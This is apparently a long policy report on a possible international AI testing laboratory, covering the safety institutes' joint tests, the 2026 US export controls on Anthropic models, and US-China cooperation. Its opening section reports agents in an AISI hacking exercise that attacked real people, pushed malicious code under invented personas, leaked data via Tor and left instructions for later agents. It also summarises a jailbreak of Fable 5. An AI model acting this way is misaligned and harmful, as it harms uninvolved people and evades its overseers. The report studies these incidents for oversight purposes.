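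In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The volunteer who maintained the project rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had given the agents the internet connection, so they didn't break out of the test environment to use it. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and was slow to reconsider as models improved. Some of the exercises contained errors that made them look impossible to solve by legitimate means, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.

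Better instructions might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

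Agents like these can also leak data. AISI's security team first noticed the problem because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. One agent left public messages with instructions that later agents found and used. A joint laboratory that searched its researchers at the door but gave its models an open connection could still leak data through the models, so any cap on outgoing data should apply to them too.

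AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time. It is also adding checks that every exercise has a legitimate solution, and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. A joint laboratory would need these measures too, but it would also have to settle which country is legally responsible when an agent causes harm, a question that a national institute seldom faces. An agent running in one country might attack a company in a second, using a model from a third, during a test designed by a researcher from a fourth. Only the host state can reach the machines, so the founding treaty should make it responsible for containment, for warning the victims and for allowing an outside investigation.

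The treaty should also let the staff on duty stop any test on their own authority. AISI noticed the unsanctioned activity three days after it began on 25 July, but then shut down every run within an hour. A laboratory that had to consult a dozen governments first would not have acted that quickly.

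## What do national AI safety institutes already share?

National AI safety institutes already work together occasionally on the kind of testing that a joint laboratory would do every day. Most of this work goes through the International Network, the closest existing thing to such a laboratory. Its members share testing methods freely, but they have tested almost nothing together that a company or government wanted to keep secret.

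### A forum with ten members

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the list was the same in July 2026. The United States was the first chair. The members called the Network "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world" in a mission statement quoted in NIST's launch fact sheet (2024).

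In December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego and removed the words "AI Safety Institutes" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a new focus on the science of measuring AI. The UK became the Network's coordinator. The original plan was broader and included safety research as one of four priorities.

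The Network has no treaty, no common budget and no models of its own. At its launch it announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, but each funder kept control of its own money. South Korea's $1.8 million a year, for example, was for research by its own institute. Charities and a fund backed by AI companies provided over a third of the total. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests that joint funding could help the Network set up a secretariat and let members with few resources take part in its working groups.

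### The joint tests

The Network published three joint testing exercises in its first year. The third had two separate parts, which appear as separate rows here.

| Exercise | Models | Who ran the models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | United States, Britain, Singapore | School mathematics, reading comprehension, performance in 14 languages |
| Multilingual, 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (both open-weight) | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Responses to harmful requests in 10 languages |
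| Agents: leaks and fraud, 2025 | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | 156 tasks in each of 9 languages |
| Agents: hacking, 2025 | Two open models, both unnamed | Britain, the EU, Australia | 119 exercises from two public test sets |

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a pilot to see whether three institutes would get the same score when they gave one model the same test. On the mathematics problems, Singapore first got 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes exchanged code and records of the model's answers to find out why. The gap came from differences in how their software read the answers and in their limits on answer length. After corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%, and Britain's was 94.8%.

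The three governments got different scores on the reading test, and correcting code could not remove the difference. The Americans had put more work into their instructions and told the model to reason before answering. They scored 82.7 on a scale that combines the accuracy and completeness of the answers, while Singapore scored 77.5 and Britain 73.3. If the test had measured a dangerous ability and the governments had agreed on a danger threshold of 75, Britain would have reported that the model was safe and the other two that it was dangerous. Governments that want to exchange only pass-or-fail results therefore have to compare their elicitation methods first, and those methods are among the more sensitive things an institute has.

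The multilingual exercise is a better argument for working together, because few institutes employ people who can judge answers in Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how nine members (all but the United States) prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore ran two models and sent their responses to the other institutes, where speakers of each language judged whether the responses were acceptable. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and were weakest at resisting jailbreaks.

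The exercise also tested whether an AI model could replace the human judges. The model's judgments differed from theirs on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Often the model had accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. An institute that relied on automatic grading in languages its staff can't read would miss many of these responses.

The same nine members then tested agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. In one task, an agent had to post tweets from a file, and one of them contained a password. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the closed model passed about 46% of the leak and fraud tasks on average across languages, and the open-weight model about 23%. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it couldn't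 finish a harmless task. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed this way. The team also ran each task only once in each language, so small differences mean little.

The hacking exercises came closest to the work that governments most want from a joint laboratory. Britain, the EU and Australia ran each exercise ten times and varied one setting at a time. On the easier of the two test sets, one model solved 45 of the 79 exercises on some attempts but not on others, so testing each exercise only once could easily have underestimated the model. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. On the harder set, raising the other model's token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped.

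These findings are about elicitation, and the Network published them. The risk was small because the test sets were public and most of the changes made little difference to the scores. A method that raised a model's score from 5 exercises to 30, as in the earlier example, would have been much harder to publish.

### How far the joint tests went

Nearly all the models in these exercises were open-weight. Anyone could download them, so the institutes didn't need a company's permission or a secure building. The exception was the closed model in the leak and fraud tasks, which the institutes could test with only black-box access. The institutes shared prompts, code and the models' responses across borders.

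Even so, the institutes protected the developers a little. The multilingual report names its two models but doesn't link them to their scores, and the report on agents doesn't name its models.

The exercises were about method, and an open model suits that purpose because several institutes can run the same one. The pilot's organisers used two tests, out of three, that they knew were probably too easy to tell leading models apart. The use of open models therefore does not show that the Network asked for secret models and companies refused.

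The United States is also missing from the participant lists for both 2025 exercises, although it helped lead the pilot. It contributed indirectly, because the hacking exercises used software that the American institute had put online. South Korea and Singapore later followed up the work on data leaks together, using more realistic office and customer-service tasks (Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

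### Common methods, tools and money

In July 2026 the Network (NAAIMES) met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide is for outside organisations that run existing tests on AI models and use software to grade the answers. It tells them to decide what they want to measure before choosing a test, to check whether the model may have seen the questions during training, and to compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones.

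Part of the guide deals with the kind of disagreement that arose in the pilot. It advises testers to always grade different models in the same way. To find the most a model can do, they may adapt the instructions to each model, but should record every change and its effect. Thurnherr's framework would put detailed elicitation advice like this in the gray area, but the guide keeps to general principles that a competent tester would probably work out anyway.

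The guide leaves out most of the sensitive kinds of testing: searches for jailbreaks, tests of agents, tests that need expert knowledge, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. Some of these gaps may be temporary, since UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces that the members will turn to agents next.

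Software is the easiest thing for the institutes to share. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are programs for running tests, and both include many public tests. The pilot used both, partly to see how well they could work together. The multilingual prompts are available through Moonshot. Anyone can download these tools, including people in countries outside the Network, so a member that left would neither lose them nor take anything secret away.

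The institutes have also begun to pool some money. The British institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems safe and reliable. Canada's institute has promised 1 million of the total 29 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Other backers include Amazon Web Services and a venture capital firm. Researchers can receive grants, computing power and, if they want to start a company, access to investors. The project is closer to a common fund than anything the Network has, but it supports separate research projects and doesn't bring the members' staff together to work on one model.

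### Britain and the United States test unreleased models

The deepest sharing has been between the British and American institutes, outside the Network's joint exercises. Their governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, which the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises. The institutes planned to develop a common approach to testing, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They could share information from all their activities, as far as national laws and contracts allowed.

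The US and UK institutes soon moved from testing a public model to testing unreleased ones. Before Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, both institutes tested it and gave the company their findings. NIST describes their work as "separate but complementary tests". They did the same with OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that each ran its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and that they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results.

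This arrangement differs from a joint laboratory in that each institute dealt with the developer and had its own staff and tests, so neither had to hand a model to the other. The two could still check each other's conclusions, but they didn't publish everything that both had examined. For Claude, only the American results on biology came out, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

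Anthropic and OpenAI later gave UK AISI private tools and details of their safeguards so that it could look for weaknesses, and UK AISI worked with its American counterpart to do so. This is the most sensitive sharing on the public record, because an outsider could use such details to plan an attack on the safeguards. It involved only two governments and the two companies, rather than ten governments.

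Newer agreements between other pairs of countries are more cautious. In March 2026, Australia and Canada signed the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). Under it, they may exchange information about risks, tools and tests, do joint research and exchange staff. But the memorandum does not authorise them to share classified or sensitive information, and neither country has to spend anything.

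The arrangement between Australia and Canada would also give a company little reassurance. It isn't legally binding, and no court or outside body can settle a dispute. A country that intends to disclose the other's confidential material should "seek to provide reasonable notice". The Treaty of Almelo held Urenco's partners to much stricter terms. Either Australia or Canada can leave with six months' notice, and they would then discuss any unfinished business. The text doesn't specify whether the duty of confidentiality would continue after a country leaves.

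Australia signed a similar agreement with Britain in May 2026. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two countries promised to share information about the abilities of frontier models, including their use in cyberattacks, and may exchange staff. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources acknowledged that Australia's institute was still being set up at the time, so the agreement was partly a plan for future work.

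### What holds the institutes back

The difference between the whole Network and its two best-connected members is large.

| | Whole Network | Britain and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| General methods and software | Published | Published |
| Unreleased models | No joint test on the public record | Parallel tests, with the developer's agreement |
| Detailed tests of dangerous abilities | Public test sets and general advice | The institutes compare their methods and conclusions |
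| Company secrets | No sharing on the public record | Some developers reveal private tools and safeguard details |

Company consent explains more of this difference than anything else. In these sources, every known government test of an unreleased model depended on an agreement with its developer. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, for instance, promises "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, but only to the British institute. The British–American memorandum lists both laws and contracts as limits on sharing, so if a company's contract covered only the American institute, the Americans might be unable to show their British colleagues a transcript. A joint laboratory would need contracts that named the laboratory and specified which members could see what.

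The law also affects what institutes can share, especially when information is classified. The agreement between Australia and Canada excludes classified information but lets them make separate arrangements for exchanging information, so governments that wanted to share more could negotiate the terms. British and American law evidently allowed the tests of Claude and o1. A government can change the rules suddenly, as the United States did in 2026 when it interrupted British access to American models.

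There is less evidence about secure facilities. In May 2026 the American institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that staff from across the US government may take part. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Some of this work clearly needs a protected site, which a new or small institute may not have. But none of these sources describes a company refusing to give an institute a model because its building wasn't secure enough. A more secure building also wouldn't help an institute that had no agreement with the company.

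Institutes also sometimes withhold their own work, even when no law or contract requires it. UK AISI reports that the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but also for "selective disclosure". Under this approach, an institute withholds its questions about weapons and hacking and what it has learned about jailbreaks, to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training models on the questions. A joint laboratory would have to guard such material even if every company consented to sharing.

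## What happened when the United States restricted foreign access to AI models in 2026?

A foreign institute can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. The US government can also limit access, as became clear in 2026. In June it issued a legal order requiring one company to restrict foreign access to new models, and in September it asked two companies to do so. It lifted the order after 18 days and reportedly dropped the request in October.

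### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

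In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm also warns that a company's staff may be using a restricted model without knowing it, because office software and AI agents can send requests to whichever model is newest.

### Washington's reasons and Anthropic's reply

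The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, describes a wider fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse such models.

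Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It later tested this claim by giving other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all of the models tested, including Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a government that withdrew models over jailbreaks this minor would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with clear rules and a fair process.

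Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it was losing customers every day the models were off. But its claim was easy to check because other people could run most of the same models and the government had the Amazon report. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking for the restrictions to end. Based on the public evidence, this jailbreak was a weak reason for such a broad order.

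Some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it. The legal order applied only to Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. However, the government's caution extended beyond Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and told officials which partners had early access.

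### How the controls ended

Commerce eased the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which exempts a list of organisations "and their foreign national employees", along with Anthropic's foreign staff. A French engineer could therefore use the model at an American bank on the list but not at a bank in Paris.

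On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, help develop standards for future ones and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to block dangerous requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised US agencies expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for testing. It made no equivalent promise to any other government.

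Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations. It was still "coordinating" with the government over foreign partners, although it no longer needed an export licence to supply them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could obstruct the sale. Anthropic therefore had good reason to ask the government before sharing the model, whether or not the law required it.

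### ENISA waits until September

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access to Mythos in June. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the order had cut the agency off while some private companies kept an older version, Mythos Preview. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so access depended on which version an organisation had been using. Anthropic had given the preview to about 200 organisations, and the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed that they still had it. The European Commission said that the controls "should not be discriminatory".

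On 10 September a Commission spokesman announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The announcement came 72 days after the controls ended and nine days after Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations.

ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), so a general American ban on sharing with the EU can't have caused the delay. Brussels had been negotiating with Anthropic for access. The public record doesn't show how much of the delay came from those talks and how much from Anthropic's consultations with Washington.

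### Britain loses its early access

The UK had access to Mythos 5 weeks before the EU did. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. By late July it was running Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise that went wrong when agents took action against real people.

Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI for testing beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that similar American organisations had received the model, and described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that people familiar with the matter had told the Financial Times that the decision had caused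 concern within the British government and the institute.

Anthropic gave only a partial explanation in its announcement. It said that Mythos 5.1 was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico gave a fuller explanation, reporting that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

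A senior American official said that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official added that the developers were "American companies". President Trump said more bluntly that "globalist" organisations shouldn't interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

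The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding flaws will find them in American software, and the government would like to fix them before anyone else, even an ally, learns of them. But testing in sequence works for the ally only if the developer delays the release until the ally has tested the model. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already on sale when news of the request broke. AISI could presumably have used them as any customer could, but by then it was too late to find a problem before the public did.

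It's unclear whether the US government also prompted the decision on Mythos 5.1. Kommersant says Anthropic withheld that model after the White House request, but the first reports, in early September, described this as the company's own choice. The American official referred to a standing policy, which suggests that such a request may have existed before Politico learned of it.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so developers could give AISI early access again. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), repeated the report without immediate comment from the administration, OpenAI or Anthropic. Other outlets' reports of the reversal also rely on The Telegraph. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain,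 which was preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

AISI has continued to test American models since the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues ran new experiments with Mythos 5 for their study of the incident, published on 23 October. On 1 December the institute published results from testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off. Ordinary customers can't turn them off, so OpenAI was evidently cooperating. The results don't show whether AISI again receives every new model before release, or whether it ever received Mythos 5.1.

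### Is using a model an export?

The June order relied on the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exporting dual-use goods, software and technology. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires.

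IT Pro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* covers the politics of the order, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the best account of its legal basis. The letter containing the order cited a provision on military intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Yet it applied to everyone except US citizens and lawful residents, and it didn't explain what military intelligence work the models would assist. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

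Export rules are easiest to apply to model weights. Sending a copy from California to Geneva is an export in the ordinary sense. Giving a foreign researcher in California direct access to the weights is probably a deemed export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The Biden administration had planned a specific control on weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, which is partly why Commerce needed a letter.

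Remote use is much harder to fit into the rules. A person in London who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on a server. Harvard Law Review doubts that this counts as releasing the technology. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. This suggests that the existing rules don't clearly cover such access.

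Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, but Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's secret source code from the version that customers run, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Rozenshtein discusses another theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain information necessary for developing a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak basis for blocking all foreigners from asking about harmless subjects such as spreadsheets.

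The lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The case is that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a cautious official will stop a possible leak before settling the technical argument. That is sensible in an emergency, but it doesn't settle whether the law gives officials the power to act this way. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a court had time to decide.

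A joint laboratory would have a weaker defence than ordinary users, because its researchers might examine a model's internal activity or fine-tune the model. Both reveal more about the technology than a written answer does. The more useful the access is for safety research, the more it resembles the release of technology that the law clearly covers.

### Findings, published and secret

With a few exceptions, American export rules don't cover software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. They also don't cover the results of fundamental research, which section 734.8 of the regulations defines as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Unpublished results can qualify too, if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A company may check a draft for accidental disclosure of secrets it supplied. But the exemption no longer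 applies if the researchers agree to secrecy for commercial or national security reasons.

The exemption also covers only what the research produces. If the laboratory receives a controlled model to study, the model remains controlled, even if the researchers plan to publish everything they learn.

This gives the following rough picture for a laboratory in the United States with foreign staff.

| What the laboratory shares | Position under American export rules |
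|---|---|
| A copy of controlled weights sent abroad | An export |
| Direct access to controlled weights for a foreign researcher on site | Probably a deemed export |
| Remote questions and answers | Disputed |
| Published findings | Generally outside the rules |
| Findings that researchers intend and are free to publish | Generally outside the rules |
| Findings kept secret | Inside the rules; the need for a licence depends on the content and the recipient |

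Not every exchange covered by the rules needs a licence. Much unpublished work would be too general for a specific control, and the laboratory could share it with most countries. The most dangerous findings are harder to handle. If the laboratory published the elicitation method from the earlier example, which raised a model's score from 5 hacking exercises to 30, the method would normally fall outside the rules, but criminals could read it. If the laboratory kept it secret, letting a Dutch colleague read the file might be a deemed export if Commerce decided that the method was technology for developing cyberweapons.

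The law therefore makes it easier for a laboratory to publish a dangerous finding than to share it privately with its own members. A laboratory in the United States would need a licence or a treaty exemption to share the findings it most wanted to keep within a small group. A laboratory elsewhere would have the same difficulty with secrets that originated in the United States, because the rules also cover transfers between foreign countries and, in some cases, between people of different nationalities in the same country.

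### The November rule on remote computing

On 19 November 2026 the United States also began restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a rule that requires licences for these chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies had been able to use American chips abroad without importing them.

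The rule requires a licence for the chips, which are physical goods that export law clearly covers, because of the customer who uses them remotely. It doesn't settle whether asking a model a question is an export. But it does affect the design of a joint laboratory, because one that ran on American chips and gave Chinese companies enough computing time could need American permission even if it had trained every model itself.

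### Depending on one country's models

A joint laboratory that relied on American companies for all its frontier models could have lost access to them in one afternoon in June. Moving the laboratory into or out of the United States wouldn't have helped, because the order applied to foreigners everywhere.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a port where officials can count crates. That is a good objection to controls on files people have already downloaded, but when a model runs on its owner's servers, the servers are the chokepoint. Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours, though it had no way to cut off only some users. A laboratory would know every researcher's nationality, so a company could comply more precisely. The American staff might then keep working while their colleagues waited, which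 would keep some experiments going but would be a miserable way to run an international laboratory.

The letter of 26 June offers a better precedent, because it exempted named organisations and their foreign employees. The same wording could cover a joint laboratory, giving its researchers access because they worked there, whatever their nationality. Commerce would have to trust the laboratory's vetting, as it evidently trusted that of the companies on its list. Commerce could also withdraw the exemption with another letter.

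The September restriction is more worrying for a laboratory because it apparently involved no legal order. Officials made a request, and Anthropic seems to have complied. There was no published rule to challenge or licence to apply for. A company that needs government contracts, permits and goodwill will often do what officials ask. A treaty that dealt only with export licences would not prevent such informal restrictions, so the laboratory's agreements would also have to require the companies to provide access and bar the US government from discouraging them.

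Losing a model for eighteen days could prevent a pre-deployment test, which may last only a week, but it would be only a nuisance for a team studying how models reason, which could use an older model in the meantime. A laboratory could reduce the damage by using models from several companies, but it would need suppliers in more than one country. The September request covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, so using models from both would have given little protection.

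### What a treaty or independent models might change

Neither ENISA nor AISI had a treaty right to the models. Both relied on voluntary agreements with the developers, so the events of 2026 aren't evidence of how the US government would treat a laboratory whose members had a right to access. A treaty wouldn't guarantee access, since Congress could override it. But the Commerce Department, which issued the June order on its own, would have found it much harder to break a treaty that Congress had approved. The space station agreement lets each partner refuse transfers that would break its own export laws, and a treaty with a similar clause would still have allowed the order.

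A right to access could also require the United States to give 30 days' notice before suspending access, unless it could show the other members that there was an emergency. Researchers could then finish their tests or move them to another model. The US government would probably insist on deciding for itself what counted as an emergency, but having to present evidence would still have helped in June, when it had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of the jailbreak by the time the models were cut off.

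The episode is even less informative about a laboratory with its own models. A letter to Anthropic could not shut off a model that a European laboratory had trained and was running on its own machines. In practice, it also could not shut off open-weight models that the laboratory had already downloaded. Such a laboratory could study how models behave, and how to control them, without the US government's permission. It would still need outside access to find out what the newest American models can do, and most of its chips would probably be American.

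The two reversals somewhat reassure foreign partners, but they may be a poor guide to the next dispute. In June the government was holding back a commercial product with millions of users, and a long ban would have hurt confidence in American AI companies. Keven Knight, the head of a security company, told IT Pro that the United States couldn't restrict the models for long while China was advancing. A foreign safety laboratory brings in little revenue, so few American companies would lose money if Washington made it wait.

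## Could the United States and China work in the same laboratory?

American officials hesitated in September 2026 to let Britain test new models early, and they would hesitate far more over China. But most companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese, so a laboratory that left out either country would have little influence over many of the models its researchers worried about.

### The case for including both

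The United States and China each have a selfish reason to want the other's AI models to be safe, because an unsafe model from one country can easily harm the other. In AISI's hacking exercise of July 2026, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Companies in both countries build their products on such projects, so an American model that went wrong in a test could damage Chinese systems. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and a criminal who removed a model's safeguards could use it against an American hospital.

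The German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* adds biological threats, unintended escalation and the loss of human control over critical decisions to the dangers the two countries share. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial talks on AI and national security, said in an interview that "mutual anxiety" about AI seems to unite the two countries (Hass and Edelman, 2026).

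Common standards would also mean little unless both countries helped set them. Suppose a laboratory run by American allies decided that any model that solves 25 of its 50 hacking exercises needs extra safeguards. Chinese developers would have had no say in the exercises and might suspect that competitors had chosen ones that favoured their own models. They could ignore the threshold or adopt a laxer one. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarises a July discussion among policy experts, some of whom thought the two countries might split over standards for AI agents.

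Excluding China might also speed up an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a country that tries to win one: its rival may overtake it, the competition may start a war, and people may lose control of systems far more intelligent than they are. Rendall and his colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an aggressive American policy meant to win a race could provoke one. They also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could both overestimate their strength and enter a crisis expecting to prevail. Scientists from both countries might reduce that risk by measuring models together.

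How alarmed China would be at being excluded depends on what the laboratory does. If American allies pooled their computing power to train a frontier model, Chinese officials would have good reason to see a threat. A laboratory that only tested models would worry them less, unless they suspected it of looking for ways to attack Chinese systems.

These are good arguments for cooperating on safety, but they don't yet show that the two countries need to share a laboratory. Governments can exchange warnings and agree on tests without employing the same researchers.

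### The case for leaving one of them out

American officials worry most about theft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. The House committee on competition with China held a hearing on the same subject in April, where Chan (2026) gave the testimony *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The Chinese companies accused of distillation allegedly had to use fake accounts, but a Chinese researcher at a joint laboratory would have authorized access.

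Each country would also suspect the other's armed forces of using the results. A method that reveals a model's hidden hacking ability is as useful to a military hacking unit as to a safety researcher, and neither government could convincingly promise to use it only for civilian purposes. The Chinese state can force scientists to hand over what they know, as eleven US senators argued in January. In June, Trump signed a memorandum that, according to Brookings, orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. A Chinese official who read that would not expect an American company to withhold shared findings from the Pentagon.

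China would also gain more than the United States if both countries opened their private models to the laboratory. Anyone, including American intelligence agencies, can already download China's open-weight models, while the best American models stay on their owners' servers. This imbalance in access may shrink, because some Chinese companies have started to release their models in stages. The United States might benefit more from honest reports of accidents and failed tests in China, but it would struggle to check that the reports were complete.

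Even if both governments accepted these risks, their precautions might leave the researchers with little to do together. In the United States, entry rules and export controls would already limit what a Chinese researcher could see. American officials would also want to exclude unreleased models, elicitation methods and tests of weapons knowledge, and Chinese officials would have their own exclusions. Most of the remaining research would be safe to publish, so there would be little reason to pay for a guarded building to do it in.

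This last objection seems close to decisive for a laboratory that works with frontier models, but it is much weaker for research on how to check whether another country is keeping its promises. An inspector needs to trust the measuring equipment, and people from both sides can examine it better together than by reading each other's papers.

Opinion in Washington about talking to China on AI doesn't divide neatly by party. Semafor reports that some people see value in a dialogue but are wary of trusting China, while others think talks could backfire.

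### Views from China

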